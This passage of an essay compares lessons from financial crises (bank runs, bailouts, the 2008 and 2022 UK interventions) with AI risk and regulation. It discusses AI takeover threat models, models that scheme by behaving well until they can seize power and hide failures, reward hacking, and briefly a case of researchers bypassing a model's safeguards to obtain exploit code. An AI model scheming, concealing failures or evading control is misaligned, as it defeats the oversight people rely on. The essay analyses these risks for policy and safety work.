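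The people in this example are neither foolish nor unusually lucky. If each period has a 95% chance of being good, about one in five runs of 30 periods will be entirely good. Their mistake is to act on the estimate while ignoring how uncertain it is. After 30 good periods, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 10% on the chance of a bad period, which is well above the true 5%.

Borrowing makes the mistake more damaging. Optimistic households pay more for land, higher land prices let them borrow more, and they use the loans to buy more land. The first bad period reverses this process. People have no experience of bad times either, so one or two bad periods convince them that the bad times will last much longer than they will. Land prices drop, and households suddenly can't borrow.

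Boz and Mendoza fitted the model to American data, treating 1998 through 2006 as the good times. It reproduced 64% of the rise in household debt and 49% of the rise in residential land prices. Removing either the learning or the borrowing limit cut these effects by nearly half. The model does not explain why the good times ended in 2007, because Boz and Mendoza impose the switch themselves. It also leaves out reckless lending and bad regulation. The results therefore suggest that honest learning could have produced a large part of the boom, but they do not establish that it did.

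The most useful detail for AI is that people in the economic model learn nothing from good periods about how bad times behave. A company could likewise have years of experience with an obedient AI and know almost nothing about how a disobedient one would act. Reliance on AI would be the equivalent of borrowing. If firms respond to each quiet year by removing human checks and giving AI more control, they will be most exposed when they are most confident.

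### Does waiting teach, or using?

People in Boz and Mendoza's model learn only by observing what happens. A government can also choose how quickly to let a technology spread, and economists have reached opposite conclusions about what it should choose.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting new technology slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might be disastrous. In their example, the initial chance that it is disastrous is 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what the sector produces.

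Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the initial 20% probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss, so the safest sectors should switch first. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, about 3% of sectors should be using the new one after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. Private firms would switch sooner because they bear only part of the damage.

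A more powerful technology should spread even more slowly. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of about 40. The damage grows along with the technology, and most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a delay now costs little by comparison. (When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, this reverses, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.)

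All this depends on the model's assumption that the 20% falls at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so people learn as fast by waiting as by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this for simplicity, and that early use might help people learn. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that the values of the main quantities are hugely uncertain.

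Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm can be discovered only through use. Suppose, for example, that using an AI system everywhere brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years, with a 35% chance that it also does harm of 3 a year. With no way to learn whether the system is harmful, the expected value is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 a year, so the government should not adopt it.

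Now suppose the chance of discovering the harm in the first year equals the share of the economy that uses the system. If the government can withdraw the system, it should allow its use everywhere at once. The government expects to lose 0.05 in the first year, but it then knows for certain whether the system is harmful. In the 65% of cases where the system is safe, the second year brings a benefit of 1, so the expected total is 0.60.

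If use is permanent, starting everywhere loses 0.10 over the two years, because the government cannot act on what it learns. Starting with half the economy gains about 0.10. If a laboratory has an even chance of finding the harm without anyone using the system, the government should wait for the result.

| | The government can withdraw the system | Use is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows up only in use | Allow it everywhere at once (0.60) | Start with about half (0.10) |
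| A laboratory finds the harm half the time | Wait a year (0.30) | Wait a year (0.30) |

A more optimistic government has less to gain from experimenting. If it put the chance of harm at 30%, it would allow the system everywhere even with no prospect of learning. When use is permanent, the chance to learn makes the government more careful, so it should start with a little under 60% of the economy.

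Slower adoption is best when knowledge comes with time and mistakes are permanent, but people learn more from faster adoption when harm shows up only in use and they can undo it. AI partly fits both cases. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that only real use revealed, as Gans would expect. But limited use inside one company was enough to reveal them, and OpenAI could pause access.

This suggests that Gans links learning too closely to the scale of use. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing within 30,000 uses. If a product has 100 million uses a day (an invented figure), that is 0.03% of one day's use, and developers learn nothing more about that failure by releasing the product to everyone else. Wide use is most informative about harms that arise when many people or systems interact, such as when the ten banks all sell the same bonds at once. Gans's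 own examples are of this sort, such as a social media algorithm whose effects on behaviour appear only after it has spread. The harms Gans has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, also have precedents, but learning by doing is a poor way to study a harm that nobody could reverse.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning, since some side effects appear only when a technology is widely used and enough time has passed. A company chooses how fast to scale up, probably knows more than the regulator, and may care too little about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology can grow in each period and raising the cap as favorable evidence comes in. A company that grows more slowly than the cap allows has its own reasons for caution, and society benefits from that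 caution too.

They also prove that this is the only such policy that the regulator would never later want to abandon. That would be valuable, because governments have often loosened financial rules in good times. But they assume a regulator who wants only what is best for society. The regulators Coffee describes, who weaken a law once the public stops paying attention, might raise the cap for other reasons.

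Some alignment researchers would reject the choice between waiting and using AI. They think the failures that matter most won't be visible in weaker systems, however long people use them. On this view, more time helps researchers work out the theory of how AI systems think, but extra rounds of trial and error soon stop helping. If they are right, the priority is to raise λ, the chance that Gans's laboratory finds a harm, and neither time alone nor a large customer base will do that.

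### How much time there may be

At the learning rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, one year without a disaster lowers the chance of one only from 20% to about 19%, while thirteen such years lower it to about 12%. Whether waiting is useful therefore depends heavily on how long AI will take to develop.

Lifland and colleagues think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They rely most heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding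 up progress that much by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Most of their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of AI that can replace the best researchers between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

The evidence is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the extrapolations use staff's own reports of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues say may overstate the benefit. They also published in a hurry, though they think errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

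If they are right, the doubling time won't stay at four months. If it fell to two months, ability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 during a 46-day investigation and about 2,000 during a 22-month wait for a law. The exact size of the second figure hardly matters, because no one could sensibly write a law for a system so far beyond any they had seen.

Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel. That would leave time for about seven consecutive laws that each took as long as Dodd-Frank, whereas arrival in 2027 would leave time for none. Even so, Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. In the debate, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that civilisation needs a plan whichever of them is right.

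Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects because they take time to change how they work. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's results on judgement give them some support, and Newsroom America quotes Kapoor as saying those results did not surprise him.

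In their view, D should measure how quickly society hands work over to AI. If that doubled every two years, it would not quite double during a 22-month wait for a law, so regulation on roughly the financial timetable might be fast enough. This is a reasonable reply for harms that depend on wide adoption, such as hospitals relying on a faulty model.

The argument that slow adoption leaves time to learn is weaker for harms that don't depend on adoption. A model that escapes its developer's control, or that thieves steal, could do damage before any hospital has bought it. Companies also use their strongest models internally first, where few slow institutions can delay their use. Slow institutions are also slow to produce safeguards. A hospital that needs three years to start using an AI system may need just as long to adopt a rule for checking one.

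### Running a failure again

Developers, unlike economists, can rerun a failure, which is the strongest reason to expect faster learning in AI. METR can in theory complete the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation in about a day. In practice, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

Suppose a safeguard cuts a failure rate from 4% to 2%. A researcher needs about 1,140 trials with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with standard statistics. For an AI model, those trials might take a few weeks. For a yearly risk of financial crisis, each trial is one year in one country, so the same test needs about 1,140 country-years under each policy. That is about 40 years under each policy in 28 countries, the number that Kaminsky and Schmukler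 studied. Governments would also have to choose their policies at random. This is a large part of why economists still argue about deposit insurance, and why AI developers need not argue for as long about an equivalent safeguard.

But repetition helps with only some parts of the work. Developers first have to know that a failure happened and what led up to it. They can restart a saved model, but they can't recreate the customers, rival systems and markets it was interacting with. If the failure came from that interaction, even 1,000 laboratory runs may not reproduce it.

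Reruns also don't speed up the slowest steps. Suppose diagnosis takes two months and passing a law takes another 20. Cutting diagnosis to a week shortens the total from 22 months to a little over 20, and if ability doubles every four months, it still grows more than 30-fold in that time. Faster diagnosis helps far more when a company can change its own model without waiting for anyone else. If diagnosis takes two months and the fix takes two weeks, cutting diagnosis to a week reduces the growth in ability over the whole process from about 1.5-fold to 1.1-fold.

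## Checking whether failures are survivable and losses can be shared

Faster diagnosis helps only if people survive to use it. People have survived every modern financial crisis, and economists have measured what the crises cost.

### What a banking crisis costs

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. Median government spending on stabilising banks was 6.7% of a year's GDP in rich countries and 7.5% in poorer ones. The loss of economic output was usually larger. Laeven and Valencia estimate it by projecting each country's earlier growth forward and adding up the shortfall over the first four years. The median shortfall was about 32% of a year's GDP in rich countries and 11% in poorer ones. About two-thirds of the crises ended in less than five years, though they tended to last longer in rich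 countries.

These government costs are less than half the 16% that Calomiris and Jaremski took from older work, which changes the earlier calculation about a safeguard costing 0.5% of GDP a year. If a crisis costs only the 6.7% that a rich country's government spends, the older official expects to lose 0.28% of GDP a year and the younger one 0.17%, so neither would buy the safeguard. If a crisis costs 32% in lost output, they expect to lose 1.3% and 0.8%, so both would buy it.

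The 32% is probably too high, because it includes the effects of anything else that went wrong at the same time, as Laeven and Valencia warn. *Banking Crises without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020) uses bank share prices from 46 countries, going back to 1870. After bank shares fell by at least 30%, GDP was typically 3.4% lower three years later than it would otherwise have been. Even if GDP stayed that far down for four years, the total loss would be about 14% of a year's GDP. That figure is probably too low for a severe crisis, since the sample includes milder episodes.

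Most of this damage did not depend on a panic. When bank shares fell as far without one, GDP was 2.9% lower after three years. MIT News' *Not all banking crises involve panics* gives the figure from the published version of the study as 2.7%. When panics did occur, they came on average seven months after bank shares had fallen by 30%. Similarly, the AI failures that cause the most alarm may not be the ones that do the most harm.

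### What Danatbank's failure did to German politics

GDP figures also leave out some of the worst consequences. In July 1931 Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed after the bankruptcy of a textile company whose debt to it equalled 80% of the bank's equity. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, compares German towns by how heavily their firms had depended on the bank. Incomes fell by 7.8 percentage points more in the exposed towns, on top of an average fall of 14 points. Exposure also raised the Nazi party's vote share by up to 2.9 points between September 1930 and July 1932, or about 15% of its average gain.

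In towns with a long history of anti-Semitism, Danatbank's presence added 6 points. Dresdner Bank, another large bank, failed in the same crisis and did similar economic damage without the same surge in Nazi votes. Newspapers had singled out Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and the Nazis presented the crisis as proof that Jews controlled finance. Hardship seems to have increased Nazi support most where people already had somebody to blame. After 1933, the towns that had depended on Danatbank also had more attacks on synagogues and deported a larger share of their Jewish residents.

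Exposure to the bank did not predict Nazi votes in any earlier election, so the exposed towns were probably not just more extreme to begin with. Comparing towns can't show how Germany as a whole would have voted without the crisis, and most of the Nazi gain came from other causes. But by Laeven and Valencia's definition, a crisis ends once output and credit have both grown again for two years. Germany's economy could meet that test even though the deaths of the people the country had deported were permanent.

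### Who pays when a bank fails

Financial losses are bearable partly because many people share them. Suppose the small bank from earlier, with assets of 100, capital of 5 and debts of 95, owes 60 of that debt to insured depositors. If its loans lose 12 in value, the owners lose their 5 first, and others must bear the remaining 7.

If all the lenders have an equal claim, the uninsured ones lose about 2.6. The deposit insurer covers the remaining 4.4 and recovers it by charging other banks. If the government rescues the bank, taxpayers pay the whole 7 and the uninsured lenders lose nothing. A government can also create money to cover the cost. If that raises prices by an extra 5%, nobody is charged directly, but everyone with 1,000 in cash loses about 48 in purchasing power.

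In the United States, taxpayers bore much of the cost of the 2008 crisis. *The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) estimates the direct cost of the rescues at $498 billion, or about 3.5% of GDP according to *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas, 2019). Of this, $311 billion went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies. The large institutions' unsecured lenders benefited most at the time, because the rescues left most shareholders with little or nothing.

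Other estimates of the cost range from less than zero to many trillions. The news organisation ProPublica's running total of cash paid out and received showed the government $97 billion ahead by September 2018. Lucas instead values each rescue at about the time it was made, when the government could easily have lost far more. Suppose somebody pays 100 for a bet that returns 110 on heads and nothing on tails. The bet is worth 55, so the buyer overpaid by 45 even if the coin lands heads. The estimates in the trillions mostly come from the opposite mistake of counting all the money at risk as if it were lost.

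### How sharing losses encourages the next risk

Suppose the small bank's owners can earn a safe 2 or take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 15. The gamble loses 2.5 on average. But the owners can't lose more than their stake of 5, so they gain 2.5 on average from the gamble and prefer it to the safe 2.

To break even, lenders who stood to lose the other 10 would demand an extra 10 whenever the gamble paid off. That would take the owners' whole gain and leave them no reason to gamble. Lenders who expect a rescue have no reason to demand extra, so the gamble goes ahead. Calomiris and Jaremski cite Texas in the 1980s, where deposit insurance led weak banks into risky property lending. Lucas (2024) says in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* that governments in rich countries carry a large and growing share of credit risk and under-report its cost. If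 so, much of this encouragement to gamble is hidden from the public.

Governments can still have good reason to share losses. Lucas considers the $498 billion large enough to ask whether taxpayers could have been better protected, but small enough that trying to abolish bailouts might cost more than it saves. Laeven and Valencia think government support, along with stronger banks, helped keep the pandemic from setting off a wave of banking crises. Societies can reasonably accept moral hazard as long as they can survive the worst failure it leads to.

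### The dispute over the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the worst AI failure would kill everybody. Submarines became safe partly because early ones flooded or exploded and engineers learned from them. "Humanity doesn't have the luxury of maturing the field of AI alignment" in this way, they write in the book's online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*

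Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect warnings to make up for this. The submersible Titan carried sensors to monitor its hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the readings changed permanently, but nobody at the company that ran it treated this as an emergency. It imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the lack of a mature theory for identifying dangerous readings, and they think AI developers lack one too. But the events also fit a simpler explanation, that the company disregarded warnings. In 2018 it fired its director of marine operations after he warned that monitoring would not be enough.

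Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, explains why safe experiments might not be enough: "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence". A weak AI that reasons correctly will know that it can't overpower people, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it could, just as lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible, and in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) he grants that people might manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

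Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he expects them to be well prepared, because "we will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments". For example, researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, and they have standards they can't yet meet for understanding a model's workings. His main worry is that nothing forces companies to use these opportunities before building the next system. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions than for science.

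The two positions are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from weaker systems, and replies to the 2026 essay point out that the disagreement is over whether they will learn enough. Historical analogies can't settle that. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe, one of Yudkowsky's examples, despite its experience with earlier probes, but the first Moon landing succeeded.

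In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) uses the Moon landing to make this point, and writes that "in AI alignment, you do still get to learn from non-existential failures". Carlsmith also shows that the phrase "first critical try" is too broad. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. The level of concern should depend on whether failure is likely and whether safer tests resemble the real thing closely enough.

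Carlsmith then asks when AI systems would first be able to disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four situations.

| AI systems could take over if... | How people might prevent this situation |
|---|---|
| one system tried alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| several systems cooperated | Harder: limit how they communicate, and rely less on AI to restrain other AI |
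| several systems sought power within a short period, without cooperating | Harder still, because blocking communication is not enough |
| several systems sought power over a long period, without cooperating | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to correct each attempt |

The third situation has a close equivalent in finance. The ten banks that sell the same bonds don't need to conspire, since they are all responding to the same fall in price. A war or natural disaster could similarly give many AI systems a reason to seek power at once.

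Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system can ever take over, which would remove the most familiar kind of critical try. Yudkowsky objects that plans like this would themselves have to work the first time. That is a fair objection to any plan that relies on AI systems to restrain one another. It is a weaker objection to not building a system that powerful, but neither Christiano nor Carlsmith is counting on that.

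### The arithmetic of ruin

If each serious failure has the same chance p of being final, then

chance of surviving n failures = (1 − p)^n

A risk that looks acceptable for one failure can be too high for a policy that allows many. If each failure carries a 1% chance that people don't survive it, they survive 20 failures 82% of the time. At 5%, they survive 20 only 36% of the time, and their chance of surviving drops below half at the fourteenth.

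This treats the chance as fixed, which leaves out learning. Suppose the first failure has a 5% chance of being final, and people learn enough from each failure to halve the chance for the next. They then have about a 90% chance of surviving an unlimited number of failures. If they learn more slowly, so that the chance falls to a half of 5% for the second failure, a third of 5% for the third and so on, they have an 83% chance of surviving 20 failures, but their chance of survival falls towards zero as failures continue without limit. One reply to Yudkowsky's essay makes this point about how fast the risk has to shrink.

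More capable systems, by contrast, raise the chance that a failure will be final. If that chance starts at 1% and grows by a tenth with each failure, the probability of surviving 20 failures is 56%, compared with 82% if it stays at 1%. The long-run safety of trial and error thus depends on how much people learn from each failure compared with how much more dangerous the next one is.

### What survivors can infer

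The number of failures people have already survived is a poor guide to p, because anyone able to look back will find that people survived all of them. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each go through 20 failures with a 5% chance of ruin each time, and another 1,000 with a 1% chance. About 358 of the first group and 818 of the second survive, and historians in both groups of survivors will find that their civilisation came through all 20 failures.

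A historian who knows only this much could reason that most survivors come from the safer group, so their own civilisation has a 70% chance of being in it. On this view, surviving 20 disasters is weak evidence of safety. On another view, it is no evidence at all, because any historian would have to find a record of survival. Philosophers still disagree about which view is right, but on both, survival alone can't show that the risk is small.

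This is much less of a problem for banking crises. They often hit several countries at once, but never all of them, so if one had destroyed a country, economists elsewhere would have written it down. Countries also survive bank failures because these destroy claims on bakeries and factories but leave the ovens, machines and bakers in place. After 2019, losses in Lebanon's financial system came to more than three times the country's yearly GDP, which was a catastrophe for its people, but the country still exists. Neither reason would apply to an AI that could harm everybody at once.

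In one analogy from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, people climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everybody. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest the world is like this. But the lower rungs would feel just as solid if the top one was going to explode. A comment on the review adds that people who climb gradually still have to generalise from failures they can study to one that kills them.

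Near misses are better evidence of risk than survival is, because survivors can count them. If an AI had nearly escaped its developer's control five times, people would have good reason to worry. A long search that found no such attempts would be more reassuring than the fact that everyone is still alive, provided the AI could not have hidden any attempts.

### Can insurance or the courts spread AI losses?

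Ordinary AI losses are insurable in principle. Suppose 100 companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing 100 units of money to an AI error. Together they can expect to lose 100 units a year, so each could buy insurance for a little over 1 unit a year. The chance of five or more companies suffering the loss in the same year is only about 0.3%.

If all 100 companies use the same AI model, a shared flaw could make them all fail together. Each company's risk is still 1%, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of owing 10,000 in a single year. Insurers also have little past data for setting prices. Some specialists sell cover for mistakes by chatbots and other AI products, but in the United States, standard policy wording introduced in January 2026 lets general insurers exclude harm from generative AI.

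Courts can also move losses from victims to developers. The European Union's revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI product will generally have to show that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. American courts are still working out how far ordinary product liability law applies to AI.

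But a court can take only what a company has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $0.5 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk. Its position is much like that of the small bank's owners, who can lose only their 5. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to what the insurer could pay.

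Sharing a loss also requires someone outside it to pay. When the American deposit insurance fund runs out, the insurer borrows from the Treasury and must recover the money from banks that are still solvent. Lucas notes that taxpayers could still lose if those banks couldn't repay the money without becoming insolvent themselves. An insurer can turn to reinsurers and a government to its taxpayers, but if a loss includes everyone, nobody is left to pay or be compensated.

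Moral hazard works differently when a loss would kill everyone, since the people who caused it would die too. That gives AI developers a reason for caution that lenders expecting a bailout don't have. But a developer who thinks only of their own life counts only one of about eight billion deaths, and may weigh it against a very large personal gain if things go well.

### Learning from failures that aren't fatal

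Most AI failures harm few people or none, so developers can learn a lot from them without putting everybody at risk. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy that relies on this. Developers accept that they may build a misaligned model by accident, and prioritize safeguards that would let them catch and fix it, like the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

Fixing the faults behind small failures protects people from a fatal failure only if those faults could also cause the fatal one. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 small failures a year and have a 1% yearly chance of causing a fatal one. Developers then fix enough faults to cut the small failures to 100 a year. If the same faults were behind the fatal risk, it may have fallen to 0.1% as well, and people have a 98% chance of surviving the next 20 years. If the fatal risk has a different cause, it is still 1%, and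 their chance is 82%. The published count of failures would be the same in both cases.

Which case is more likely depends on how models go wrong. One reply to Yudkowsky argues that reward-hacking misalignment wouldn't be an existential failure, whereas a model that schemes to take power would make alignment a one-shot problem. A model that cheats on tasks or misunderstands instructions will probably do so in both small and large ways, and fixing the small failures should help with the large ones. A scheming model has a reason to behave well until it can take power, so developers may never record the failures they most need to study. A catch-and-fix strategy could still work if developers can detect a scheming model by examining its internals or by tricking it into acting too early.

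People also have to avoid using the extra safety to take more risks. If developers halve the failure rate per task and companies respond by giving AI three times as many tasks, the number of failures rises by 50%.

The means of correcting a failure must also survive it. NASA built its Viking 1 lander so that engineers could update its software on Mars. In November 1982, after the lander had worked there for six years, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

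## Checking whether authorities can step in after a failure

A failing bank is easier to help than Viking 1 was, because the central bank, the government and the courts usually keep working. Between them they have five main tools.

| Tool | What it does | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Lend | Gives a firm cash so that it needn't sell assets in a hurry | Good collateral, and a lender that can't run out of money |
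| Guarantee | Removes the reason to withdraw first | A guarantor that people believe can pay |
| Buy assets | Puts a buyer into a market where everyone else is selling | Assets that will still be worth something after the panic |
| Halt trading | Gives people time to find out what is happening | People who can use the time, and no other market to sell in |
| Take over a failing firm | Keeps deposits and payments available while the owners lose their money | Courts that will enforce the takeover, and somebody able to run or buy the firm |

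### Lehman Brothers and AIG

On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, US officials called the heads of the big Wall Street firms to the New York Fed and told them that no public money would be available to save Lehman Brothers. The bankers spent the weekend reviewing Lehman's assets and working out how they might help finance a sale to the British bank Barclays. On Sunday the British regulator refused to let Barclays guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote, which would have taken weeks. Lehman had no other buyer, and it filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

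By then the insurer AIG was also running out of cash. It had promised to cover losses on huge amounts of mortgage securities, and when rating agencies downgraded it on Monday evening, it had to hand over billions more in collateral. Private banks failed to arrange a loan. At 9pm on Tuesday the Federal Reserve announced it would lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took almost 80% of the company in return.

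Officials later said that the Fed could lend only against adequate collateral, and that AIG had sound insurance businesses to pledge while Lehman had nothing comparable. Years afterwards, the economist Laurence Ball went through the records and concluded that Lehman did have enough collateral. Experts who have all the documents still disagree, so officials had little hope of being sure over one weekend. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) argues more generally that these decisions come too fast for anyone to separate firms that are short of cash from firms that are insolvent.

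Saving AIG didn't end the panic. That same Tuesday, the money market fund that had lost money on Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth only 97 cents on the dollar, and investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds that week. On Friday the Treasury guaranteed the funds, backing an industry of more than $3 trillion with $50 billion meant for stabilising the dollar. The run subsided, and the Treasury never paid a claim.

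Banks were still losing their funding, though. Congress voted down a $700 billion rescue on 29 September, and share prices plunged. Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. Ten days later the Treasury summoned the heads of nine large banks and pressed them all to accept a total of $125 billion in government capital, while the deposit insurer offered to guarantee banks' new debt. These measures and similar ones in Europe ended the worst of the panic about a month after Lehman failed, but that was too late to prevent a deep recession.

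### The Bank of England's thirteen days

British pension funds had borrowed to buy long-term government bonds, whose value rises and falls with the cost of the pensions they have promised. Many did this through specialist investment funds. Suppose one of these holds £100 of bonds and borrowed half the money to buy them. If bond prices fall by 30%, it has £70 of bonds and still owes £50, so its own money has shrunk from £50 to £20. To get its borrowing back to half, it must either collect £15 from the pension funds to repay debt or sell £30 of bonds and repay debt with the proceeds. If many funds sell at once, prices fall further and they all have to sell more.

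Bond prices fall when yields (the returns that buyers demand) rise. Yields jumped after the British government announced large tax cuts on Friday 23 September 2022, and the Bank of England's deputy governor described what followed in a letter to Parliament (Cunliffe, 2022). On Monday the yield on 30-year bonds rose about half a percentage point. Fund managers warned that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term bonds quickly, in a market that had been trading £12 billion a day. Tuesday morning was calmer, but by evening yields had risen another two-thirds of a point, and managers told the Bank that many funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning. Staff worked overnight on a plan, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. Late on Wednesday morning the Bank announced that it would buy bonds on whatever scale was needed, and the 30-year yield fell more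 than a point that day.

The Bank had allowed itself to buy up to £5 billion a day, but in the first six days it bought only £3.7 billion in total, about 12% of the maximum. Most of the effect evidently came from the promise to buy. Buiter and Sibert call this credibility, and criticise the Bank for weakening it by announcing a firm end date.

In a further letter, Cunliffe (2022) explained that managers expected the heaviest selling in the last week of purchases, so the Bank doubled its daily limit on 10 October. The next day it began buying inflation-linked bonds, which it had never done before and which required its staff to build new systems. Andrews reported that the Bank's governor told the funds that evening, "You've got three days left now." The purchases ended on schedule at £19.3 billion. By 12 January 2023 the Bank had sold all the bonds for £23.1 billion, according to the Bank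 of England's *Asset Purchase Facility Quarterly Report*.

On Cunliffe's account, the plan was ready only hours before the first funds would have begun to fail. But Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* notes that several people in the industry rejected talk of a widespread collapse of pension funds. The government also abandoned much of its tax plan in mid-October, so it is hard to credit the Bank with all of the later calm. However, yields dropped on 28 September, more than two weeks earlier.

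The Bank had pointed out the risk of borrowing by these funds in 2018, when it checked whether large pension schemes could cope with a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates. In 2022 the 30-year yield rose by 1.6 points in a few days. In a speech afterwards, *Looking through a glass onion*, Andrew Hauser, who ran the Bank's market operations, asked how much protection the public should provide and how much private firms should buy for themselves. The slides for the speech also include the question "Must it keep happening by trial and error?"

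### What a central bank can create

In both crises people wanted safe money, which a central bank can create in any amount. Much of the danger also came from what people expected each other to do, so a believable promise could remove that danger with little spending.

The law also helps authorities step in. On 25 September 2008, regulators seized Washington Mutual, a very large savings bank, and sold it to JPMorgan the same evening. Its branches opened as usual the next day. This was possible because a bank consists mostly of legal claims, which courts can transfer or cancel.

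Finally, almost everyone involved wants the system to survive. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, recall that the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded rival banks to help contain the panic of 1907, and say that officials have been able to "twist arms" in the same way. The Treasury did so with the nine banks in 2008.

Once a misaligned AI system had spread, nobody could step in the way a central bank does in a financial crisis, so Mehta concludes that more depends on measures taken beforehand.

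This is convincing for the failure Mehta has in mind, but some AI failures are more like bank runs. If a hospital's AI provider collapses, the hospital needs a working model, which a government could keep in reserve along with the computers to run it. If customers abandon a sound model because of a rumour, a trusted inspection might bring them back, as the bank inspections of 1933 did with depositors. When a model has the wrong goals, however, people lack control over it, and an authority cannot create control by announcing it. A promise can change what depositors do because they act on their expectations, but it does not change the model. Officials could also assume that the bankers wanted the system to survive, but they cannot assume that such a model's goals include this.

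Brunnermeier suggests keeping each model off the market until the authorities have a more capable one. That might let them keep up with a fast-moving failure, but they would have to trust the stronger model, which is at least as hard as trusting the weaker one.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government tried something close to a trading halt in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

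The department did this with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that officials had often sent such letters to firms exporting chips to China, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the department cited its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The letter was novel because it treated remote use of a model as an export. The department's published opinions, the earliest from 2009, had said that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to cover it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

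Governments stretch the law in financial crises too. Danielsson and Uthemann cite research finding that politicians and courts will accept suspending the law if it stands in the way of a rescue. It is unknown whether courts would be as tolerant of an AI order, so officials can't count on having this power next time.

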